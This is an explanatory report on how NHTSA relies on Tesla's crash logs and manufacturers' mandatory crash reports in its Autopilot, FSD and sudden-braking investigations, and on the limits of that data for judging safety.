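In NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, the source of the data mattered more for the crash rate than for the pattern of crashes. NHTSA acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's telematics left the real crash rate uncertain, and it found Autopilot crashes that the telematics had missed. It still concluded that there was a pattern of frontal crashes that attentive drivers would have avoided. That conclusion depended on the details of particular crashes, such as how long the hazard had been visible and whether the driver braked, and further crashes of the same kind would only have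 strengthened it.

The agency reasoned similarly in its investigation of FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that limits in Tesla's data and labeling had kept the company from identifying crashes uniformly, which could have led to under-reporting. ODI still upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, based on nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million cars. Nine crashes are too few for a reliable crash rate, but they are a reasonable basis for investigating further, especially since FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead, or never detected it, in each of the additional crashes that ODI found in Tesla's responses. An upgrade only continues the investigation, so it needs less evidence than a recall does.

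The minimum count of Autopilot crashes is reliable only if the crashes are classified correctly. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation started with 956 crashes in which Autopilot was alleged to have been in use. The agency set aside 81 of them because they had nothing to do with Autopilot or because the system was not fully engaged. Investigators often need the manufacturer's logs to make that judgment, so a dishonest manufacturer could lower the count without hiding any crashes, by supplying logs that falsely showed Autopilot was not involved.

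A minimum count doesn't allow comparisons between manufacturers either. Most of the other companies that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, while Tesla's cars often report them automatically. If NHTSA compared only the counts, it would penalize the company that knew most about its own crashes. The agency said that it avoided this by also examining the circumstances of the crashes, and that automatic reporting did not fully explain the difference between Tesla and the others.

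Missing reports matter much more when NHTSA closes a case without action. ODI's closing document on sudden braking, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026), lists about 25,900 incidents after the removal of duplicates, and no collisions. When a count is zero, statisticians often divide three by the number of observations to get a rough upper limit on the rate, which here is about one collision in 8,600 incidents. But the calculation assumes that collisions were as likely to reach the file as harmless incidents. Drivers may be more likely to report a collision, but a driver hit from behind may report an ordinary rear-end crash and never mention that the Tesla braked for no reason.

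NHTSA's standard disclaimer about closed cases therefore matters for more than legal reasons. It also appears in NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which contains the 40 percent figure.

### Evidence that hurts its supplier

A manufacturer has a motive to leave out records that make its product look dangerous, but little motive to invent them. So investigators can generally rely more on a Tesla log showing that a car gave its driver no warning than on a Tesla statistic about how many lives FSD could save.

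The fact that a record hurts the company supplying it is a better reason to trust that record than to trust the whole collection. Suppose a company has logs from 50 crashes, ten of them very damaging to it, and gives NHTSA 30 logs that include only two of the ten. Every log may be genuine, but the collection still makes the serious failures look about a third as common as they are. A company can also benefit from admitting that its records are patchy, because the admission offers an innocent explanation for a low count.

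A log showing that the driver turned the wheel just before a crash could help Tesla in a dispute over who was steering but hurt it in a dispute over whether drivers understood the system. In the 55 crashes that followed an accidental override, NHTSA blamed a combination of inattentive drivers and the system's design, because a tug on the wheel could cancel Autopilot's steering while the cruise control kept the car moving.

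A company may also admit to a problem because it wants a mild remedy. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars over Autopilot. The recall is weaker as an admission against interest than Tesla's estimate that every car had the defect would suggest. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla says it acted "while not concurring with the agency's analysis" and to resolve the investigation. It described the defect as controls that might not be sufficient to prevent drivers from misusing Autosteer. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Such an update costs a manufacturer far less than replacing parts or withdrawing the feature.

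NHTSA later opened a recall query because cars that already had the update had crashed and its own preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Tesla had also told the agency that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The recall report is therefore decent evidence that Tesla preferred a recall to continuing the dispute, but weak evidence of what the company believed about the defect. It is even weaker evidence that the remedy worked, because Tesla had an interest in saying it did.

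### Can a manufacturer's data support a claim of safety?

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the people with the best access to the evidence are often the least independent. A company that operates an automated driving system knows the mileage and the circumstances of each failure and has detailed logs, so excluding it would often make a rigorous evaluation impossible. They cite Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which compared its crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Nobody could have made that comparison from public crash reports, which contain no mileage. Lin and colleagues would accept such work if the company explains how it collected the data, defined a crash and built the benchmark, and they want independent replication where feasible.

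A letter to NHTSA from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), makes the opposing case in criticizing Tesla's claims for FSD. Tesla itself chooses which crashes to count, which cars to compare and when to stop attributing a crash to the software, and the choices the senators list all favor FSD. A company might defend any one of these choices, but Tesla makes them all while having a large financial interest in the answer and keeping the underlying records secret. Tesla's telemetry is also most likely to fail in the crashes that do the most damage, and the senators say that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of the crashes it reports to NHTSA. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University whose work the senators cite, dismisses Tesla's report as "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

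The senators' argument depends more on Tesla's secrecy than on its interest in the result. Waymo has just as much to gain from looking safe, but according to the Reuters investigation in Carrier Management, it publishes its method, compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, and submits its results to peer-reviewed journals. Outsiders can then judge whether the definitions are fair and whether the conclusion goes too far. To check whether crashes are missing or someone has altered a log, they still need the underlying records, or other records to compare them with. The senators are right that nobody should accept a claim of improvement on Tesla's word, but their argument is much weaker against a finding of defect based on Tesla's own crash logs.

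Lin and colleagues mainly argue that data collected so that a company can comply with a rule may be accurate and still be useless for comparing systems, as crash counts are without mileage. They propose that evaluators write down the claim and the evidence it would need before they look at the available data. The paper estimates no crash rates, so it doesn't show how far any particular comparison is wrong. But following this order would have helped in 2017, when NHTSA needed the mileage at which each car received Autosteer and went ahead without it.

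NHTSA accepts that its compulsory crash reports have this limit. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency describes the reports as an early warning of possible defects and says it did not design them for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It refused requests to collect total mileage, saying this would change the purpose of the reports and burden companies. It noted that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also declined to require independent verification because that would delay the reports, and because it already looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and owners' complaints.

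Relying on manufacturers' crash reports is a reasonable way to look for defects, because a report can prompt an investigation before anyone has verified it or knows how many other crashes went unreported. But it leaves NHTSA without routine data for testing a company's claim that its system prevents crashes. When Reuters asked about Tesla's safety claims, NHTSA referred the question to the Federal Trade Commission. Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road type and the method behind any public safety claim. That would let the agency calculate crashes per mile, though the mileage would still come from manufacturers.

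## What can the crash reports that manufacturers must file show?

NHTSA has no routine source of mileage data, but since 2021 its Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems within days of learning about them. The reports help the agency find crashes that deserve a closer look. They are nearly useless for comparing the safety of different companies' systems, mainly because companies differ so much in how they learn that one of their cars has crashed.

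### Which crashes companies must report

The Order applies only to the companies that NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, suppliers of driver-assistance equipment and operators of driverless vehicles. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report anything. NHTSA expects about 43 companies to report Level 2 crashes each year, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its notice about renewing the Order's paperwork approval.

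The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company must report a Level 2 crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, and if the crash had at least one of these results:

- someone died
- someone went to a hospital for treatment
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user
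- an airbag deployed in any vehicle involved

A company must file the report within five calendar days of receiving notice of the crash. If it reports late, incompletely or untruthfully, it risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA says the 30-second window allows for the time it takes to hand control back to the driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. Since 2023, "engaged" has also covered failed attempts to switch the system on. The window therefore includes crashes in which the driver took over too late, but also many that the system did nothing to cause. For example, if a truck rear-ends a car that is waiting at a red light with its Level 2 system on, and someone goes to a hospital, the carmaker has to report the crash.

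NHTSA's Autopilot investigation gives some idea of how common such cases are. ODI reviewed 510 crashes that Tesla reported under the Order between August 2022 and August 2023. According to NHTSA's April 2024 statement, investigators set aside 82 because another vehicle was at fault, 65 because they could not tell what had happened, and 50 because the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot or the system was not fully engaged. Together these make up 39 percent of the reports.

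### How the rules have changed

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) was stricter than the current version. Six weeks later, the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) changed the website and form but not the reporting criteria. Later amendments, starting with the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), relaxed the deadlines and then the criteria.

| Version | Level 2 crashes to report | First report due after notice | Other duties |
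|---|---|---|---|
| June and August 2021 | Death, hospital treatment, tow-away, airbag deployment, or involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | One day, with an update on the tenth day | A monthly report even when there was nothing to report |
| April 2023 | The same | One day, or five if the only trigger was a tow-away or airbag | The same, and every named company connected with a crash must report it |
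| April 2025 | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | No monthly report without a crash, and usually only one company reports each crash |

NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about the most noteworthy crashes. These are reasonable grounds for the longer deadline. Four extra days matter little when a company may not hear of a crash for weeks, or when a report arrives months late, as some of Tesla's have.

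The other changes of 2025 lost more information. A Level 2 crash no longer needs a report if a car is towed but no airbag deploys and no one is taken to a hospital, unless the crash involved hitting a pedestrian or similar road user. The number of reports could therefore have fallen in the summer of 2025 without any system becoming safer. Dropping tow-away crashes also makes trends harder to compare with earlier years, even though NHTSA gives that same drawback as one reason not to shorten the 30-second window.

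Companies with no crashes used to have to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. Without that requirement, it is harder to tell why a company has filed nothing. It may have had no crashes, heard of none, or broken the rules. A supplier's report could also have revealed a crash that the carmaker had left out, although NHTSA found that duplicate reports from carmakers and suppliers had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion.

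### How a company learns of a crash

A company's duty to report a crash starts when it receives "notice", which the Order defines broadly. Notice can be data sent by the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report the crash even if it has not verified the facts or disagrees with them, but it does not have to look for crashes.

Tesla usually gets an automatic report of a crash only if the crash sets off an airbag or a similar device and the car's antenna and cellular connection still work. Otherwise, someone has to tell the company about the crash. NHTSA found that Tesla did not know about some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones.

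Only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment, but many of the rest are too minor for the Order to cover, so Tesla does not necessarily miss 82 percent of the crashes it should report. The gap matters most for crashes that must be reported even though no airbag deployed. If a car knocks down a cyclist at low speed, or a passenger goes to a hospital with a neck injury after a moderate collision, the car may transmit nothing.

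Many companies instead rely on customers to report crashes. The owner files a claim, and the company then collects information and may inspect the car. The owner usually also has to mention that the driver-assistance system was on, but after a fatal crash, the person who knew what the system was doing may be dead. If nobody mentions the system and the car kept no record of its use, the company has no reason to file a report. NHTSA acknowledges that its files may omit crashes for this reason.

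Ford was slow to learn of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, citing the NTSB's investigation, recounts that Ford learned of a crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Ford's programs for evaluating the system were already receiving data from its cars, but Ford had not designed them to transmit crash data. Ford could have reported the Philadelphia crash within a day of learning of it, as the old deadline required, and NHTSA would still have received the report a month after the crash.

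### The dispute over renewal

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, no one has to answer a federal agency's standing request for information unless the White House Office of Management and Budget has approved it. The office last approved the Order in March 2023, for three years. In March 2026 NHTSA invited comments on extending that approval for another three years. It received 14 comments, four of them from one person, and announced in May that it would seek approval without changing the Order.

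Most of the comments supported an extension. AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle administrators, called the Order NHTSA's main structured source of timely, mandatory data on such incidents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) described it as the only national requirement of its kind.

Consumer Reports also supported renewal, but it objected to the definition of notice and to letting companies redact their accounts of crashes. It wants NHTSA to make companies identify and report crashes whenever they are technically able to receive data from their cars or monitor the cars' performance. NHTSA kept the definition, replying that notice can come from any source, not just telematics.

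The objection still stands because the definition, though broad about information that reaches a company, lets the company decide how much information to collect. A manufacturer that never sets up crash notification will file fewer reports than an equally safe rival that does, so it may look safer. Consumer Reports' proposal would reduce that advantage for companies whose cars already send back data. It would not help with cars that cannot transmit data, and NHTSA would have to define what counts as a capability.

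The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the US, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to file reports. NHTSA refused because companies can file early to avoid a weekend. The association also disputed the agency's estimates of the work involved. NHTSA estimates two hours a report and 19,208 hours a year for all companies, including those with driverless vehicles, down from 31,319 under the earlier rules. At the average labor cost NHTSA uses, about $126 an hour, that comes to roughly $2.4 million a year. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be modest for what NHTSA calls a primary source of information on defects in these systems.

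One commenter wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the Order. NHTSA declined, saying that the reports had informed many investigations. It also plans to write the Order into its permanent regulations, which would give companies and consumer groups another chance to argue over the definitions.

### Why the counts cannot rank manufacturers

NHTSA first published the results in June 2022. Its *Summary Report* (2022) covers 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems that 12 companies had reported by May 15. Tesla reported 273 and Honda 90, with Subaru third. Before the release, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation correctly warned that the counts would not be enough to judge how safe the systems were, though its members had an obvious interest in saying so.

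Tesla reported about three times as many crashes as Honda. To find out how their crash rates compared, one would need to correct for the share of crashes that each company knew about and for the miles that its customers drove with the system on:

**Tesla's crash rate ÷ Honda's = 3 × (Honda's capture rate ÷ Tesla's) × (Honda's miles ÷ Tesla's)**

NHTSA's files show only how many crashes each company reported, which was 273 for Tesla and 90 for Honda. As a hypothetical example, if Tesla learned of 90 percent of its reportable crashes and Honda of 20 percent, Tesla would have had about 303 crashes and Honda 450. If customers of both companies drove the same number of miles with the systems on, Honda's crash rate per mile would be about one and a half times Tesla's. If Honda's customers drove three times as many, it would be about half of Tesla's.

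Requiring companies to report mileage would only partly solve this. Tesla already uses telematics to total the miles its fleet drives, but a company that learns of crashes from its customers may have no record of how far they drive with the system on. Mileage also would not show how many crashes are missing from the reports.

The reports are also poor evidence of how serious the crashes were. In the first release, companies gave the severity of injuries for only 98 of the 392 crashes. Six of those 98 were fatal and five caused serious injuries. Together they make up 11 percent of the 98, but that share can't be applied to all 392, since companies may have been more likely to learn of an injury when it was severe. Dividing 11 by 392 would assume that nobody was killed or seriously injured in the other 294. NHTSA also left one more fatal crash out of the chart because a field on the form was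 blank.

Counting rows in the files can be misleading too. Under the earlier rules, a single crash could produce an initial report, a ten-day update and later revisions from the carmaker, and another set from the supplier. NHTSA tries to match reports of the same crash, but this can fail if, for example, a company gets the vehicle's identification number wrong. The agency warns that the number of reports is "not a meaningful safety metric". Companies have also confused Level 2 systems with more advanced ones on the form.

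The company writes the description of what happened, often before it has all the facts. It must update the report if it receives new information on certain points, but it does not have to look for that information. NHTSA publishes the reports as companies submitted them, apart from redactions and a few fields that it adds.

Researchers sometimes treat the crash reports as a national sample. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) analyzed 2,703 rows of data from 2021 to July 2024, covering Level 2 and more highly automated vehicles. It used a clustering algorithm to sort the crashes into four groups, then looked for conditions that tended to occur together. The paper describes its results as nationally representative, although NHTSA warns against assuming this.

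Palit and colleagues found that airbags deployed in most of the crashes, but such crashes are also much more likely to enter the files, because airbag deployment is one of the Order's triggers and one of the main events that prompt a Tesla to transmit data. They also filled gaps in the numerical fields with the most common value, which can make crashes look more alike than they were. Their method can describe the reported crashes, but it cannot show which conditions make a crash more likely, because the data include no driving without a crash.

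The number of reports has grown. In 2026 NHTSA estimated that it would receive 3,704 initial Level 2 reports a year, which it said was consistent with the number received under the 2025 rules. That is nearly eight times the annual rate in NHTSA's first data release, even though the Order now covers fewer kinds of crash. Many more cars have these systems, and companies may have become better at learning of crashes. The systems or their drivers could also have become more dangerous, but the counts alone can't be used to tell how much each factor contributed.

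### What the reports are good for

Before the Order, NHTSA learned about Level 2 crashes from the news, owners' complaints, quarterly early warning reports and companies that chose to notify it. Under the Order, a manufacturer identifies the car and reports how it was moving before the crash, whether the system was engaged and what data are available. NHTSA can then follow up before someone repairs or scraps the car. It keeps the five-day reporting deadline because valuable evidence may otherwise disappear.

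The reports can also show that similar crashes keep happening. In 68 of the 510 Tesla crashes mentioned earlier, the front of the car struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes added to the pattern that supported NHTSA's finding that Autopilot had a defect. ODI had video and logs for only some of the 510 crashes and otherwise relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions. Where it lacked the recordings, it used Tesla's list of the available material to judge how confident to be in its assessment. Its conclusions matched those from 446 mostly earlier crashes that it had examined in more detail, which is some evidence that the missing recordings did not lead it to the wrong conclusions.

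In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, after only five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). NHTSA has named comma.ai in the Order since 2021, so the company must report crashes like these once it learns of them.

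The Order is much less useful for faults that drivers usually manage to correct. Under the Order, a crash has to involve a physical impact, and in 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. ODI identified no collisions in its sudden-braking case, so none of the incidents in that file would have required a report.

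## How has NHTSA used Tesla's data in defect investigations?

Tesla supplied most of the incident records in two long NHTSA investigations. One, into Autopilot, led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, and the other, into sudden braking, ended in June 2026 without action. The Autopilot finding is better supported because NHTSA could study hundreds of crashes and test the cars itself, while its decision on braking depended a good deal on finding no crashes in the records.

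### The 956 Autopilot crashes

ODI opened the Autopilot case in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002. That August NHTSA (2022) sent Tesla a list of cars that had crashed and asked for log data on when each car had last warned the driver, whether it had detected hands on the wheel, and how the driver had steered and braked. It also asked for testimony and expert reports from lawsuits over Autopilot crashes, including those by the other side's experts, who had no reason to favor Tesla.

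NHTSA asked for Tesla's mileage with and without the system too, but it published no crash rate, and its finding did not need one.

ODI reviewed the 956 alleged Autopilot crashes. It assessed 446 of them in detail, using logs, event data recorders, video from the cars' cameras and other information. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's reports under the Standing General Order. NHTSA sorted the crashes as follows.

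| Result of ODI's review | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
| Tesla lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Driver seemed to cancel Autosteer by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| FSD Beta crash | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 |
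| Unrelated to Autopilot, or system not fully engaged | 31 | 50 | 81 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| All crashes | 446 | 510 | 956 |

The defect finding concerns the 467 crashes in the first three rows. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, also shows where ODI found them. Owners' complaints to the agency covered only 12, Tesla's answers covered 259, and crash reports under the Order or media stories covered 421. Many crashes appeared in more than one source. Without information from Tesla, ODI would have had far fewer crashes to study.

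Both parts of the review include the same three types of crash, but in different proportions. Frontal crashes make up 57 percent of the relevant crashes in the detailed part and 31 percent in the later part, while crashes involving lost grip rise from 21 to 43 percent. NHTSA does not explain the change. It may have been more likely to learn of severe frontal crashes before the Order took effect, or ODI may have classified some crashes differently because of Tesla's written accounts. In either case, the totals do not reliably show how common each type of crash is.

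### Did the drivers have time to react?

The 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA linked to the defect were all frontal and killed 14 people. Four of the 131 crashes that ODI could not assess were also fatal, which is one reason the agency says "at least 13".

ODI examined 143 frontal crashes in detail, and in 109 of them it could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 of those 109, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, in which a car travelling at 70 mph covers about 500 feet. In 19 of those 59, it was visible for ten seconds or more. Only eight drivers had less than two seconds to see the hazard.

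The missing measurements could change these proportions, but not enough to undermine the finding. If the hazard was visible for less than five seconds in all 34 crashes without a measurement, the share with at least five seconds falls from 54 percent to 41 percent. If it was visible for at least five seconds in all 34, the share rises to 65 percent.

ODI also had data on the driver's response in 135 incidents. Drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82 percent of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78 percent.

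These figures can't show that Autopilot makes drivers less attentive. Every driver in the sample crashed, so the sample leaves out anyone who looked up and braked in time. People driving manually also crash because they aren't looking. Estimating how many crashes Autopilot causes or prevents would require comparing these crashes with similar ones in manually driven Teslas, and NHTSA published no such comparison.

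But NHTSA's conclusion was narrower. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged, and many still did nothing about a hazard in plain view. That is good evidence that the requirements were too weak, regardless of the crash rate.

### What NHTSA learned without Tesla

ODI sent information requests to other manufacturers of Level 2 systems and tried their cars alongside Tesla's. It concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a capable system that was easy to switch on. Tesla's competitors had an interest in making their systems look careful, so their written answers need as much caution as Tesla's. The vehicle evaluations are more convincing because ODI's staff could see for themselves how each car behaved.

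In ODI's tests, Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, then switched Autosteer off. The other systems let the driver steer, then resumed lane-keeping on their own. This difference helps to explain the 111 crashes in which drivers seemed to have cancelled Autosteer by accident. NHTSA could discover the difference without Tesla's logs, but it needed crash data to see that it could have serious consequences.

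The agency also used its own human-factors specialists, who study how people interact with machines, and reviewed published research on partial automation. After a fatal crash in July 2023, in which a Model Y hit a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, ODI inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. ODI also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telematics had missed.

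Outsiders have had much less information than NHTSA. Mihalascu (2021), in *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential*, reported that Tesla had filed answers as confidential early in the investigation. NHTSA later published its crash counts and described its method, which is more than it did in 2017. But outsiders can't tell from the totals whether ODI put a particular crash in the right group.

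### Tesla's position and the recall

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in a series of meetings from October 16 to December 4, 2023. Tesla decided on a recall on December 5, though it rejected the agency's analysis. In its recall filing, Tesla stressed that the driver is always the operator of the car and is responsible for staying attentive. It said the risk arises when a driver "misuses" Autosteer.

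Tesla also identified nine warranty claims that might be related to the problem, whereas ODI had found 467 crashes. The difference may be because owners make warranty claims when something seems broken, and in most of these crashes Autopilot may have been working as Tesla designed it. An agency that relied on warranty claims would have had little reason to suspect a defect.

In its closing document, NHTSA says its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in the recall filing. The phrase overstates their agreement, because Tesla had expressly rejected the agency's reasoning.

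Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, almost 99 percent, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate only shows how many cars received the new software. On the day it closed the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 to examine whether the software works (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The agency appears not to have published a result.

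The query began with 20 crashes involving updated cars, and ODI knew about most of these crashes through the Standing General Order. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental override. The crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it helped, because NHTSA had not published how far the updated cars had driven or how often similar cars crashed without the update.

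NHTSA's own test was more informative. Engineers at its Vehicle Research and Test Center covered the camera that watches the driver, compared cars before and after the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The test doesn't show how the update performs with the camera uncovered, but it gave NHTSA a reason, independent of Tesla's data, to doubt the remedy.

The agency then asked for the data it would need to measure the effect on crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) required Tesla to give the date each car installed the update, weekly mileage with Autopilot on for cars with and without the update, and counts of the warnings drivers received. If Tesla's records are complete, this would avoid the gaps in mileage that spoiled the 2017 comparison. NHTSA would still have to separate the recall's effect from that of other changes, such as the weather and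 the separate updates Tesla had released to reduce hydroplaning crashes and some crashes in turn lanes.

### Why NHTSA closed the sudden-braking case

The braking investigation, PE22002, began with owner complaints. ODI had received 99 complaints about unexpected braking by the end of 2021 and 314 by February 16, 2022, when it opened the case. By the end of the investigation, it had 1,182 owner complaints and 25,731 records from Tesla. NHTSA closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, and announced the decision three days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

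Tesla doesn't seem to have held back the complaints. The total after ODI removed duplicates was 25,900, which suggests that about 1,000 of ODI's 1,182 incidents were also in Tesla's records. But in a later investigation, NHTSA sent Tesla copies of the complaints it held. If it did the same here, some of the overlap may be complaints that Tesla copied into its answer. Tesla's data also showed that some of the braking problems coincided with its decision in mid-2021 to stop using radar and rely on cameras, which suggests a possible cause that reflects badly on the company.

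NHTSA gave several reasons for closing the case besides the absence of collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop, and drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency also judged that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

That last judgment depends on how hard the cars braked. The typical loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds could be anything from gentle braking at about 0.15 g (10 mph over three seconds) to braking at about 0.9 g (20 mph in one second), which is close to the hardest that most cars can manage on a dry road.

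Suppose a Tesla slows from 70 to 50 mph in one second and stays at 50. The driver behind takes two seconds to react and then brakes fairly hard, at 0.5 g. The gap between the cars shrinks by about 70 feet before their speeds match. A driver following one second behind has about 100 feet, which is enough to avoid a collision, but a driver following half a second behind has only about 50 feet and hits the Tesla. NHTSA's judgment is therefore reasonable for most traffic and for milder braking, but doubtful for tailgaters when braking is severe.

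In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked for the peak deceleration, average deceleration and duration of 148 recorded events classed as false-positive slowdowns. These measurements could show how severe the braking usually was, but NHTSA did not include the results in its closing document.

### What a few missed collisions would change

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) asked Tesla to state, for each record of the braking problem, whether anyone had alleged a crash. Tesla's answers would not reveal a rear-end crash that the company had never connected with the problem.

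The Standing General Order might have helped find such crashes. In the Autopilot investigation, ODI set aside 165 crashes because another vehicle was at fault, and one would expect a Tesla hit from behind to be in that group. NHTSA does not mention in its closing document whether ODI checked those crashes for sudden braking. The braking investigation covered Tesla's adaptive cruise control, but the Order would miss any crash in which the driver was using only that feature, because it is not a Level 2 system on its own.

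A single collision would show that sudden braking can cause a crash, but it would hardly prove an unreasonable risk in a fleet of 695,000 cars. Several might well have kept the case open, since ODI upgraded its investigation of FSD in poor visibility on the basis of nine crashes and opened the openpilot case after five. Those cases aren't perfect comparisons, because people died in both, and being hit from behind after a partial slowdown may be less dangerous. Five collisions among 25,900 incidents would be fewer than one in 5,000, so ODI could have wrongly closed the case even if Tesla's records were right about the outcome in 99.98 percent of incidents. Five extra crashes would not have changed the Autopilot finding.

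The best reason to believe NHTSA is that none of the 1,182 complaints in its own file reports a collision either. "Phantom braking" had been in the news for years, and an owner who was hit from behind after the car braked for nothing had a strong reason to blame Tesla. The rough rule that gives a limit of one collision in 8,600 for all the incidents gives about one in 390 for the complaints alone. If owners who had a collision were at least as likely to complain as those who didn't, ODI could be fairly confident without Tesla's records that collisions were uncommon, but it needed those records to conclude that they were very rare.

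### What the fall in complaints can show

NHTSA also relied on the drop in reports, to three in the first half of 2026. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected braking, and they may well have worked.

However, the updates arrived when publicity was at its height, around the time NHTSA opened the investigation. Complaints tend to follow publicity, so they would probably have declined afterwards even if the cars had kept braking unnecessarily as often as before. Owners who had already complained had little reason to do so again, and others may have learned to keep a foot near the accelerator or stopped using the system. The three reports in 2026 are good evidence that few owners were still motivated to complain, but they are a weaker measure of how often the cars still braked unnecessarily.

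A better measure would be the number of unnecessary braking events per mile driven with the system on. Tesla might be able to estimate this from its logs, for example by counting how often drivers pressed the accelerator to cancel braking on an empty road. NHTSA did not publish this rate. Its 2024 request also covered newer Model 3 and Model Y cars for comparison, but the closing document contains no results for them.

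NHTSA used similar reasoning in April 2026 when it closed an investigation of Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move a Tesla remotely. Tesla had issued software updates to improve obstacle detection, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The agency cited "low incident occurrence and low incident severity", according to Electrek. A low count is more persuasive when the worst likely outcome is a scrape in a parking lot rather than a collision on a highway, because a few missed incidents would matter less.

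### The FSD investigations

Since October 2024 NHTSA has opened two major investigations of FSD on the road, and it learned of the incidents in very different ways. The table shows how many incidents each case included when NHTSA closed the Autopilot and braking cases, upgraded the visibility case and opened the traffic-violation case. Totals exclude duplicates.

| Investigation | Owners' complaints to ODI | Tesla's answers | Order reports and media | Total |
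|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 12 | 259 | 421 | 467 |
| Sudden braking | 1,182 | 25,731 | None listed | 25,900 |
| FSD in poor visibility | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| FSD traffic violations | 44 | 0 | 14 | 58 |

Owners usually notice when a car runs a red light, but they are much less likely to know that glare impaired its cameras. None of the nine visibility crashes was identified through an owner's complaint. NHTSA has few alternatives to the manufacturer's data for investigating that kind of fault.

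NHTSA did not need any records from Tesla's answers to open the traffic-violation case in October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that entered intersections on red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA worked with the state police and transportation authority. The repetition suggested a fault in how FSD handled that intersection, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address it.

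However, the agency had to ask Tesla for data to find out how common such violations were. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires the company to provide miles driven with FSD on and off, along with logs, video and a timeline for each crash. NHTSA also told Tesla to describe how it had searched for relevant incidents.

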